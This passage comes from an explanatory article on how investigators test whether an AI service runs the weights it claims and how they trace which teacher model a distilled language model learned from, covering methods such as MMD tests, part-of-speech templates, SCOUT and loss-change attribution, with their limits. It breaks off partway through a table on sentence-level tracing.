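*Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), addresses a different problem. Many companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, and a customer may want to know whether a service is really running the weights that Meta published. Gao and colleagues collect replies from the service and from the published weights, then calculate the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the two. For each prompt,

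MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two replies from one source, q and q′ are two from the other, E is the average over many such pairs, and k measures how similar two replies are. The MMD is zero if replies from different sources are, on average, as similar as replies from the same source.

The simplest k is 1 for identical replies and 0 for all others. With a fixed set of possible answers, the MMD is then the sum of squared differences between answer frequencies. Suppose an investigator asks two models 100 times each to pick blue, green or red (the numbers are invented).

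| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 30 | 60 | 10 |

Multiplying the two models' shares for each colour and adding the products gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37. Squaring each model's shares and adding them gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 for both models. The PhyloLM similarity is therefore 0.37/0.46, or about 0.80, and the distance is 0.22. The MMD is 0.46 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.18, which equals the sum of the squared differences between the shares, 0.3² + 0.3² + 0².

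Two samples from the same model also differ a little by chance, so the test has to establish how large a difference chance could produce. One way is to pool the 200 replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups of 100 and recalculate the MMD. In this example, fewer than one split in 10,000 would reach 0.18, so the models almost certainly differ. With only ten replies from each model in the same proportions, about a quarter of splits would reach the observed MMD, and the test would be inconclusive.

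Long replies are almost never identical, so the simplest k is useless for them. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. They had models continue passages from Wikipedia, using 25 prompts and collecting an average of ten replies per prompt. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected slight changes to a model, such as rounding its weights to save memory, in a median of 77.4% of trials.

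In the summer of 2024 they audited 31 services from nine companies, and 11 of these differed from Meta's weights. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.)

Later methods compare other kinds of answers. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the simple version of the MMD to models that can call tools, such as a search engine, and compares how often each model selects each tool in set situations. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that uses probabilities as well as text. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model the service claims to run. The auditor then ranks the service's reply among the local replies by its probability under the local copy. If both are the same model, every rank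 is equally likely, so ranks that bunch together indicate a different model. The auditor must be able to run the reference model, which rules out Claude and GPT.

These tests are good at deciding whether two sources are the same model, but a dispute about lineage is about whether one model was derived from another. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B very gently, and after only 42 training steps their test could tell it from the original more than half the time. A student model is never identical to its teacher, so a result of "different" does not rule out distillation.

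The size of the distance is more informative, but it does not follow ancestry closely. Among 13 models, Gao and colleagues found that those from one family were usually closer to each other than to models of the same size from other families. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4, both from OpenAI, were not close. In the audit, models from different developers could also be close. Llama 3 8B was about as far from GPT-3.5 Turbo as Meta's weights were from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B (0.03).

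Perplexity's replies varied less than those of the published weights. Gao and colleagues print three of its continuations of a book reference, and all three give the same publisher and year. If Perplexity was running Llama with settings that reduce variety, changing the settings can shift a model's answer distribution as much as replacing the model with another company's. In the colour example, halving the temperature would change model A's shares from 60, 30 and 10% to about 78, 20 and 2%, giving an MMD of 0.05 between the same model's answers at the two temperatures.

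### From closeness to descent

Yax and colleagues tested whether distances can recover a family history on five models with a known history. Developers had derived all five from Mistral 7B, either directly or through intermediate versions. The researchers drew the tree with *neighbour joining*, a standard method in genetics that repeatedly joins two models or groups that are close to each other compared with their distance from everything else. The tree from the mathematical prompts matched the true one exactly. The tree from the computer code prompts had the right branches, but its root, which represents the oldest ancestor, was in the wrong place.

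That error follows from the method. Swapping the two models in either formula above doesn't change the distance between them, so the distances contain no information about which model came first. A program that draws a root has to choose its position by some other rule. Yax and colleagues drew their later trees without roots for this reason.

Biological tree methods also assume that common ancestors are extinct. But Mistral 7B, the ancestor of the chat models OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, is still available. A tree that includes all three models puts each at the tip of a branch, so it doesn't show that the other two descend from Mistral 7B.

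When Yax and colleagues extended the comparison to 111 open and 45 closed models, most families formed clusters, but OPT, Pythia and Falcon were mixed together. These come from three different organisations, none of which had built on another's model. What they have in common is that each organisation trained on its own version of the Common Crawl web archive. (Comparisons of closed models are less reliable, because most chat services add hidden text to the prompt.)

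Sun and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose by fine-tuning the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. The models became more alike because both were trained on ChatGPT's dialogues, though neither was trained on the other's output.

Similar ability may also make models' outputs alike. In Yax and colleagues' data, a model's distances to other models predicted its benchmark scores fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.68, even for model families not used to fit the prediction. This is unsurprising when the prompts are unfinished lines of mathematics, since two models that can work out the next step will often write the same thing.

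Another experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how easy it is to mistake a measure of similarity for evidence of descent. They added Microsoft's open model Phi-4 to the five chat models of their main classifier, trained a classifier on five of the six, and gave it the sixth model's answers.

| Model left out | Label most often given to its answers |
|---|---|
| Grok | ChatGPT (82.8%) |
| ChatGPT | Phi-4 (55.9%) |
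| DeepSeek | Phi-4 (76.0%) |
| Phi-4 | ChatGPT or DeepSeek (most answers) |

Claude's and Gemini's answers also tended to receive the label ChatGPT.

The result for Grok is weaker evidence than it looks that xAI trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, because the classifier was closed-set and had to give each of Grok's answers one of five wrong labels. The high percentage also does not establish that the two models are very similar. A model with a consistent style will tend to get the same label every time, even if its answers are only slightly closer to that candidate's than to the others'. When Grok was among the candidates, Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished it from ChatGPT with 97.7% accuracy.

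A model's most frequent label does not reliably identify its teacher. If it did, the table would make ChatGPT a student of Phi-4, and Phi-4 a student of ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The release dates rule out ChatGPT learning from Phi-4, since OpenAI released GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT in the experiment, in May 2024, and Microsoft did not present Phi-4 until December. Microsoft had also trained Phi-4 on a large amount of synthetic data, so Phi-4 is much more likely to have picked up habits from models like GPT-4o than the reverse. This evidence comes from how and when the companies made the models, not from the classifier, which would have given the same labels if GPT-4o had learned from Phi-4.

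The labels also depend on which models the classifier can choose from. If Sun and colleagues had left out Phi-4, the ChatGPT answers assigned to it would have been assigned to Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek, and a reader could have drawn a different conclusion about OpenAI from the same texts.

A family tree is also limited because it gives each model only one place. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model released with the R1 update, by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the new R1's reasoning. The model therefore has two parents, Qwen3-8B for its initial weights and R1 for its training text. A tree program can put it near Qwen or near R1, but cannot connect it to both. Parsimony has the same limitation. In the example with four models, B may have picked up "unsettlingly" by training on C's outputs, but the program recorded two independent changes because a tree cannot represent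 a phrase passing from one branch to another.

The program returns a tree for any set of distances, so the reader can't detect this from the output. Suppose models A and B are 10 units apart, and a third model, trained equally on the outputs of both, is 5 units from each. A tree fits these distances perfectly, with A and B at the ends of two branches of length 5 and the third model where the branches meet, which is also where the common ancestor of A and B would appear.

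## Finding a student's teacher from its text alone

A student's teacher can be identified from the student's text only if training leaves traces specific to that teacher. Sun and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the UltraChat prompts and another copy on Gemma 2 9B's answers to the same prompts. A classifier could then tell the two students apart with 98.9% accuracy, almost as well as it could tell Llama from Gemma (99.9%). The students started with identical weights, so the difference must come from the teachers' answers. By contrast, models trained on the same teacher's text become harder to tell apart, as the Llama and Gemma models did after learning from the same ChatGPT dialogues.

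However, neither experiment identifies a teacher. The classifier learned from labelled answers by the two students themselves, and an investigator with a suspect model has no such labels. The investigator has text from the suspect and each candidate teacher, and must find a feature that passes from teacher to student. Two students can differ clearly because of their teachers without either writing much like its teacher.

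### Why resemblance is a poor guide

Wadhwa and colleagues studied this harder problem with GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, as the student. The five candidate teachers were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The students learned to summarise news, medical papers and film reviews, to answer multiple-choice questions, or to follow general instructions. For the multiple-choice questions, each student trained on the correct answers and on the reasoning its teacher wrote to reach them.

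The obvious approach, picking the candidate whose text most resembles the student's, can identify the wrong teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues measured resemblance by word overlap and by BERTScore, which uses a neural network to match words with similar meanings. For a student of Llama 3 8B that answered science questions, word overlap was 0.54 with its real teacher but 0.56 with both Llama 3 70B and Mixtral. BERTScore was also higher for Llama 3 70B than for the real teacher, at 0.71 compared with 0.65. On news summaries, word overlap was highest with the right teacher, but BERTScore was slightly higher for a wrong one.

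Similarity had an average AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.52. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true match scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would get 0.5. A likely reason for the poor result is that the task determines most of the words. Two summaries of the same article will share its names and facts whoever wrote them, and this shared material outweighs the few words that depend on the teacher.

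Wadhwa and colleagues also tried the teachers' *perplexity* (the exponential of the loss). They expected each teacher to assign the lowest perplexity to its own student's text. But Gemma, for example, gave much higher perplexities to film-review summaries from its own student. A weak student's mistakes may raise perplexity under every candidate teacher, including its own, while bland sentences get low perplexity from all of them. Perplexity would then depend more on how well and how predictably the student writes than on which model taught it.

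Similarity also fails with newer students, so GPT-2's weakness is not the whole explanation. Rawat and colleagues trained 19 students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and compared the runs of words they shared with four candidate teachers. This identified the correct teacher for all seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, two of the six students of Qwen3-8B, and none of the six students of gpt-oss-120b. A test on Llama's students alone would have shown perfect accuracy, but a measure that favoured Llama regardless of the real teacher would produce much the same pattern across all 19.

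### Asking a model to judge similarity

A language model can compare texts on more than word overlap. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, had a model compare pairs of answers to the same prompt for style, logical structure and detail, and rate their similarity from 1 to 5. (One author works at 01.AI, a Chinese company that develops language models.) With GPT-4o as the reference, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.63, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17. Another version of GPT-4o scored 4.24. Lee and colleagues interpret high scores as a sign of heavy distillation.

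To validate the measure, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for three passes over the evaluation data. Its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third. This shows that distillation can raise the score, though training and testing on the same data probably exaggerates the effect. The experiment doesn't show that a high score implies distillation, and their results for reasoning models on mathematics problems suggest that it doesn't.

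| Model | Compared with | Relationship | Similarity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | none disclosed | 4.68 |
| o3-mini | o1-preview | same company | 4.67 |
| o1 | o1-preview | same company | 4.50 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | student | 3.78 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | student | 3.77 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | student | 3.25 |

R1 scored closer to OpenAI's o1-preview than OpenAI's own o1 did. Similar ability is a likelier explanation than DeepSeek having distilled o1-preview, because the models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1 scored far lower against their teacher than R1 did against o1-preview. If the score measured descent, these known students should be near the top of the table. Similar ability was also the likelier explanation for some of the closeness that PhyloLM measured.

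### Part-of-speech templates

Wadhwa and colleagues had more success after discarding the words and keeping only the grammar. A *part-of-speech template* is a sequence of word classes. Take the sentence "The film offers a quiet triumph":

| The | film | offers | a | quiet | triumph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| determiner | noun | verb | determiner | adjective | noun |

"The senator gave a short speech" contains three part-of-speech templates of length four: determiner–noun–verb–determiner, noun–verb–determiner–adjective, and verb–determiner–adjective–noun. Another sentence can contain the same three templates while sharing almost none of its words. If a model often uses phrases like "a complex and delicate issue", the template determiner–adjective–conjunction–adjective will be frequent in its text on any subject. A student may copy the construction but fill it with different words.

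Wadhwa and colleagues found the 50 most common templates of length four across the five teachers' outputs. They trained a logistic regression on the teachers' texts to predict each text's author based on which of these templates it contained. They then applied it to the students' texts and measured how often it identified the right teacher. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on runs of one to four words and on BERT embeddings. Chance accuracy was 0.20.

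| Task | BERT | Runs of words | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Medical summaries | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Film-review summaries | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Science questions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Questions about physical relationships | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| General instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The templates identified the teacher correctly 51% to 71% of the time, which is well above chance but far below the 97% or more that classifiers reach when they identify a text's author. They beat runs of words by 13 points on common-sense questions but by only two or three on news and medical summaries, and they did slightly worse on general instructions, the task closest to training a chat assistant. The table is therefore better evidence that grammar carries some information about the teacher that survives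 distillation than that templates are the best way to find it.

These accuracies are for single texts, but an investigator could collect thousands from one suspect and take a majority vote. If 55% of a student's texts are attributed to the right teacher, the vote will identify that teacher. But the accuracies are averages over five students, and most of one student's texts could still be attributed to the wrong teacher. In that case, collecting more texts would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

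### How far a result on GPT-2 carries over

A student's text mixes its teacher's habits with its own earlier ones. GPT-2 had already learned to prefer certain constructions from web pages, and fine-tuning shifts these preferences without erasing them. GPT-2 is also too weak to imitate everything its teacher does. When a teacher writes long sentences with several subordinate clauses, GPT-2 may lose track of the structure and produce a sequence of word classes that no teacher would use. The task was harder still because four of the five candidate teachers formed two pairs, each from a single developer, and models from the same developer are likely to share habits.

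A larger student should be able to copy its teacher more closely. In Lee and colleagues' results, the Qwen students' similarity to R1 rose with size, from 3.25 at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.65 at 7 billion and 3.77 at 32 billion. Part of this rise could be because larger models solve more of the problems correctly.

Other differences could make large students harder to trace. GPT-2 had no earlier training as an assistant, so almost everything assistant-like in its answers came from its one teacher. A commercial model may learn from several teachers and from human-written examples, then receive further training that rewards particular answers. Wadhwa and colleagues say that additional fine-tuning and multiple teachers could obscure the signal, but they did not test either.

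*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer students, including some that were trained further. Its method, SCOUT, also uses word classes, in runs of three to five. It averages each candidate's responses into a profile instead of classifying texts one by one against learned weights. It drops the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates, then measures how far the student's responses are from each profile.

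SCOUT also corrects for candidates that resemble everyone. For a student S and a candidate T, it computes

Z(S, T) = [d(S, T) − m(T)] / σ(T)

where d(S, T) is the student's average distance from T's profile, m(T) is the other candidates' average distance from it, and σ(T) is the spread of those candidates' distances. The lowest Z wins. Suppose a student is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.36 from candidate B. Raw distance favours A. But if the other candidates average 0.28 from A and 0.46 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases, Z is +0.4 for A and −2 for B. The student is no closer to A than other models are, but it is unusually close to B, so SCOUT picks B. (The numbers are invented.)

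Jang and colleagues first tested this on twelve public models that various groups had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. That training included no R1 text for ten of the twelve. Choosing from ten candidate teachers, SCOUT identified R1 for all twelve models on each of four prompt sets. Wadhwa and colleagues' template-based classifier identified R1 for nine models on mathematics prompts but only one on conversational prompts. Both methods used the same responses, so the text contained evidence that the older classifier did not detect.

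SCOUT's score of twelve out of twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of these models descend from the same two students and share one teacher, R1. A method that answered "R1" too readily would get the same score. The only check against this was on the two base models from which DeepSeek had made the students, and SCOUT did not name R1 for either.

The stronger test used new students with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, trained on three different teachers. SCOUT chose from four candidates and had to pick the same teacher on two prompt sets by a sufficient margin. It picked the right one for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation, compared with 14 and 11 for the older templates. Without the correction for general resemblance, it got 17 and 12 right. The correction mattered little in mathematics, so most of the gain there must come from the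 profiles and the larger set of patterns. These are the developers' own tests, but they suggest that text-only attribution is easier for students fresh from distillation than it looked with GPT-2.

Further training does not necessarily remove a teacher's trace. Jang and colleagues followed thirteen public models through their training checkpoints. On mathematics prompts, each model moved closer to its teacher at distillation and, after further training, was still closer than it had been at the start. Dream-7B, which had learned from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved closer to both. These results show that traces can persist, but because the researchers already knew the teachers, they don't show that an investigator could have identified both.

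Jang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on other text can make it impossible for SCOUT to recover an earlier teacher, and that its accuracy drops sharply when the pool contains models closely related to the true teacher. The second problem is serious for commercial models because a company may sell several similar versions at once.

### Naming a family instead of a model

An investigator who asks only which company's models a student learned from doesn't have to tell closely related models apart. Ko and colleagues adapted their method ATLAS to answer this question, with GPT, Claude and Gemini as the only candidates. ATLAS needs only the student's text, because it computes probabilities with its own adapted copies of Qwen2.5-7B. They tested it on six public models with known teachers, two taught by each family. For every student, ATLAS attributed most texts to the right family, with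 accuracy ranging from 63.3% to 93.6%. The two GPT students had different base models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that ATLAS was detecting the teacher rather than the base model.

Ko and colleagues then applied ATLAS to commercial models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. It assigned 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts, 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM 5.2's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. They treat these figures as measures of resemblance and do not assume that any distillation took place.

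A large share for one candidate is not surprising when there are only three, so ATLAS also allows "none". It rejects a text if none of the three adapted copies predicts it better than the original Qwen2.5-7B. It rejected at most 0.4% of the texts from the commercial models, but 68.2% and 74.6% of those from Falcon3-7B-Instruct and Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, which have no reported distillation from the three families.

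This contrast could have a cause other than distillation. Falcon3 and Granite 3.0 are small models from 2024, while the commercial models are much newer and more capable, and might write more like GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 for that reason alone. A better comparison would be a recent, capable model known not to have learned from any of the three families, but such a model may be hard to find because the web contains so much model-written text.

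## Finding a teacher by comparing a model with its earlier version

A student model's text alone does not show which of its habits came from a teacher. An investigator who has an earlier version of the model can partly separate these habits from older ones by measuring what changed. Rawat and colleagues do this by checking which candidate teacher's text is more probable under the later version than under the earlier one.

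Rawat and colleagues adapt *membership inference*, a family of tests for whether a model trained on a particular text. These tests work because models tend to have lower loss on texts they trained on. An outsider investigating distillation rarely has the training texts, so the method uses new replies from each candidate teacher. A student that picked up its teacher's habits should also have lower loss on these replies, even though it never trained on them.

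### Measuring the change in loss

The investigator first chooses a set of prompts. The developer's real prompts are usually unknown, so the investigator takes substitutes from public collections. After sending them to every candidate teacher, the investigator computes the loss of each reply under two models, the suspected student S and the reference model R. For candidate T's reply y to prompt x, the score is

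f(T, x) = −[ℓ_S(x, y) − ℓ_R(x, y)]

The score is positive when the reply is more probable under the student than under the reference. The method averages each candidate's scores over all prompts and picks the candidate with the highest average as the teacher.

Suppose two candidates have the following average losses (the numbers are invented).

| | Loss under reference | Loss under student | Score |
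|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The score identifies teacher A because training lowered the student's loss on A's text by 0.30, which means that the typical probability per token rose by about 35%, compared with 5% for B's text. Raw loss would instead identify teacher B, because the trained student's loss is lower on B's text (0.65) than on A's (0.80), but B's text was already easy to predict before the training.

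The candidate teachers can be closed models, but the investigator needs the probabilities that the student and the reference assign to text the investigator chooses. Chat services generally don't provide these, so in practice the method only works on students with published weights.

### Tests on students with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students, one for each combination of four small models, three teachers and two collections of mathematics prompts. Each student learned from about 1,000 of its teacher's replies. They kept the 19 students whose mathematics scores had improved. The candidate pool contained the three teachers and Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students, so a random guess would be correct 25% of the time. They tested each student with prompts from the collection it had not trained on, and cut every reply at 2,048 tokens so that length would not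 reveal the teacher.

| Students identified correctly | Llama 3.3 70B (7 students) | Qwen3-8B (6 students) | gpt-oss-120b (6 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss adjusted for how well the text compresses | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in loss since the reference | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Raw loss identified two of the 19 teachers, fewer than guessing would. The change in loss identified all 19, even when the test prompts asked for code instead of mathematics. The evidence was also consistent across prompts, since the reported significance levels imply that gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B each ranked first on at least 197 of 200 prompts for all their students.

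These figures rule out luck in the choice of prompts, but they don't show how well the method works on other models. The experiment covered only three teachers. It also excluded the five students that had not improved, which may have been the harder cases, since a student that learned little from its teacher probably shows weaker traces of it.

To see how early the trace appears, Rawat and colleagues saved a copy of a Qwen2.5-1.5B student after every 16 training examples. The first copy was identical to the original model because training began with a learning rate near zero. After 32 examples, the method already identified each of the three teachers correctly. A correct identification therefore shows little about how much distillation took place. But the student differed from its reference only in having trained on these 32 replies. A commercial model trains on a vast number of texts between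 versions, and 32 replies among them would probably leave no measurable trace.

The reference does not have to be the exact model the student started from. For students built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the older Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked almost equally well. But when Rawat and colleagues used base models as references for these students, accuracy fell from 100% to zero for the teacher gpt-oss-120b and stayed at 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. This is probably because the score includes every change since the reference. When the reference is a base model, those changes include Meta's own post-training, which would make text by another Llama model more probable whichever model later taught the student.

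A reference can also be too similar to the suspect. If the earlier version had already trained on the same teacher's outputs, subtracting its loss would remove part of the evidence. Rawat and colleagues recommend a reference that had little or no exposure to any candidate, but outsiders can rarely verify this for recent models.

They also tested seven public models whose developers had openly trained them on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. DeepSeek made six, and an outside research group made the seventh, s1.1-32B. The ten candidate teachers included three Claude models, o1 and o3. R1 ranked first for all seven students on both prompt collections, although Rawat and colleagues did not know which prompts or filters DeepSeek had used. Using a measure of shared word sequences, they identified R1 only a third of the time, but 100% of the time when they compared each student with its earlier version. On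 these models, having an earlier version for comparison mattered more than using loss.

As in the tests of SCOUT, a perfect score is less informative because the students all had the same teacher. They had learned to write long passages of reasoning, and five of the other nine candidates either don't write such passages or hide them. That left fewer than nine plausible alternatives to R1.

### Hidden reasoning and unusual instructions

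R1's replies to one of the prompt collections averaged about 5,100 words, with fewer than 300 in the final answer. When Rawat and colleagues removed the reasoning and scored only R1's final answers, accuracy on the seven public students dropped from 100% to zero. Guessing would have achieved 10%, so the method consistently picked other candidates. Presumably the students' training had mainly made written-out reasoning more probable, and some of the other candidates' replies still included it.

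Final answers can be enough to identify a teacher if the student trained on them. The method identified Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning, as the teacher of all seven of its students. It failed with R1 because R1's students had trained on text that the investigator was no longer using. The same problem could arise with closed models such as o1, whose maker shows customers a summary of the reasoning. Investigators can collect those summaries too, so a developer who trained on them would be easier to trace than one who had somehow obtained the full reasoning.

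Instructions to the teacher can produce a mismatch too. By default, Llama 3.3 70B solves mathematics problems under numbered headings ("Step 1", "Step 2"), which appeared in all 200 replies that Rawat and colleagues checked. OpenMathInstruct-2, one of the two prompt collections, provides a template that changes this style. When Rawat and colleagues used the template to distil four students from Llama and scored them on Llama's ordinary replies, the method identified the teacher of only two.

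To reduce the mismatch, they showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers before every prompt, which encouraged the candidate to write in a similar style. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, but with four students this means one more correct identification. The true teacher won 67.1% of comparisons, up slightly from 65.9%.

Rawat and colleagues did not test the method on training data that one model wrote and another rewrote. In that case, the method might identify the first model, the second or neither.

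### Deciding whether any candidate is the teacher

A model's teacher may not be in the pool, so Rawat and colleagues report distillation only if the margin δ between the two best candidates' scores clearly exceeds a threshold τ. In the example with teachers A and B, δ is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

A significance test determines what counts as clearly. For each prompt, they subtract the second-best candidate's score from the best candidate's. The average of these differences is δ. With N prompts and a standard deviation of s,

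t = (δ − τ) / (s / √N)

Suppose there are 200 prompts, s is 0.40 and τ is 0.067. A margin of 0.25 gives a t of about 6.5, which chance would almost never produce. A margin of 0.08 gives a t of only about 0.5, so the test does not detect distillation. Comparing that same margin with zero instead of τ would give a t of 2.8, which would look convincing. Rawat and colleagues avoid this comparison because, with this many prompts, even a negligible margin in a model that was never distilled can be statistically significant.

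They add two safeguards. First, they multiply the p-value by the number of other candidates to correct for choosing the best candidate after seeing the scores. Second, they require a significant result for the same teacher on both prompt collections.

The threshold was the weak point. Rawat and colleagues tested each of the 19 students on both prompt collections, with the true teacher in the pool and with it removed, for a total of 76 cases. Comparing the margin with a threshold of 0.067 gave the right answer in 85.5% of them. For the seven public students of R1, the same threshold gave the right answer in 53.6% of 28 cases. Half of those cases had the teacher in the pool, so guessing at random would get 50%. Most of the errors were probably false accusations. The R1 student hardest to detect had a margin of 0.105 on one collection, well above 0.067, so the low threshold is unlikely to have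 missed many true teachers.

Setting the threshold on six of the R1 students and testing the seventh worked much better. The margin gave the right answer in 26 of 28 cases, and the full test detected R1 for six of the seven students. With R1 removed from the pool, the test did not identify any other model as the teacher. But this approach requires other students known to come from the same teacher. For a closed model, an investigator would usually have to train such students first.

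Rawat and colleagues examined this dependence by setting the threshold with and without students of the teacher in question.

| True teacher | Detected when in the pool | False calls when removed, threshold set with its students | False calls when removed, threshold set without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

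The size of the margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Teachers that write out their reasoning produce large margins, while Llama 3.3 70B produces margins so small that the test missed six of its seven students, even though Llama had the highest score for all of them. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students is too low for students of a reasoning model, because if that model is missing from the pool, another candidate's margin can pass the threshold and the test will name the wrong teacher. This happened in five of 19 tests in which the threshold was set using other teachers' students. How much that error rate weakens a finding of distillation depends on how common distillation is among the models tested.

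A detector with access to probabilities is not necessarily better than one that uses text alone. The full test detected the teacher for 13 of these 19 students, whereas SCOUT, under a similar rule, identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 comparable mathematics students. This comparison is rough because the two methods set their thresholds differently.

### Unusual characters in text by o1 and o3

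Rawat and colleagues observed that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 often use characters outside ASCII, a basic set of 128 letters, digits, symbols and control codes. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, the company Rumi Technologies found narrow no-break spaces, which are non-ASCII characters that look like ordinary spaces, in longer texts by o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI told Rumi that they were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning" and not an intentional watermark.

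To test whether students inherit the habit, Rawat and colleagues stored each o1 reply in two versions. One kept the original characters, and the other replaced every non-ASCII character with a code, such as \u2022 for a bullet point. They measured how much the loss on each version changed between the reference and the student. A student that has learned o1's characters should have improved more on the original version. The character gap is the difference between the two changes, and it is positive when the student improved more on the original.

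Four students trained on o1's replies to 1,000 questions had gaps between 0.057 and 0.073. For comparison, the researchers measured nine Llama and Gemma models that they did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3. Seven had gaps within 0.01 of zero. Gemma 3 12B had a gap of 0.037, more than half the smallest student gap. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B had a gap of −0.073, as large as the largest student gap but in the opposite direction. Ordinary training can evidently shift this measure as much as training on 1,000 o1 replies does.

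None of the nine comparison models was a known student of another reasoning model, so a student of any teacher that often uses mathematical symbols and typographic characters might show a similar gap. Rawat and colleagues call the signal "a cue rather than standalone evidence". A developer could also easily remove it by replacing the characters before training.

### Models whose teachers are unknown

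Rawat and colleagues also applied both measures to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows whether distillation occurred. They say the results are too preliminary for definitive conclusions, because real models may have several teachers and the candidate teachers may have learned from each other.

Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B was the most natural case for this comparison, because Alibaba had published a preview version that could serve as the reference. R1 ranked first by a wide margin on both prompt collections. R1 came out in January 2025, between the preview (November 2024) and the final QwQ-32B (March 2025), so Alibaba may have trained the final version on R1's outputs, perhaps through one of the public datasets that contain them. Alibaba's own later training may instead have led the model to reason in a similar way, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

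Rawat and colleagues used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller DeepSeek model, as the reference for R1 itself. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top, and R1's character gap was 0.94. This reference makes both results hard to interpret, because DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3. The difference between R1 and DeepSeek-MoE-16B therefore includes all of V3's training as well as the later training that turned V3 into R1. Using V3 as the reference would isolate that later training, but it would also hide anything V3 had already learned from a candidate teacher.

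R1's character gap is about 13 times that of the strongest known o1 student. Training on far more o1 text might produce a gap that large, but so might using a distantly related reference model. For example, the gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 0.32 when the reference was the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and 0.83 when the reference was OpenAI's much older GPT-2 XL.

OpenAI employs one of the researchers, helped fund the work, and has publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Any evidence that R1 learned from o1 would support that accusation. The method and code are published, though, so others can repeat the analysis with a different reference.

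The third case was gpt-oss, which has no suitable earlier version. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest, while o1 ranked low despite the large character gap. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the models with reinforcement learning and techniques informed by o3 and other internal systems. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* mentions "large-scale distillation". These descriptions suggest an internal source, so habits resembling o1's are unsurprising in gpt-oss and do not require an outside teacher.

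The low rank of o1 also has a likely explanation. Rawat and colleagues point out that o1 scores lower because, unlike R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, it does not show its full reasoning. Even if OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the reasoning of its own models, the method could still have put R1 first. A similar error could affect any model whose real teacher hides its reasoning.

### Tracing individual sentences

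Comparing versions can also show which parts of a student's reasoning resemble its teacher's. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used this comparison in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* to study what students learn from a known teacher. They had a distilled model answer new questions, then computed the probability of each sentence under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. They defined a sentence's probability as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

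They sort the sentences into four types using two thresholds. The examples below are invented and use 0.1 for both.

| Type | Teacher | Student before | Student after | How the probabilities compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
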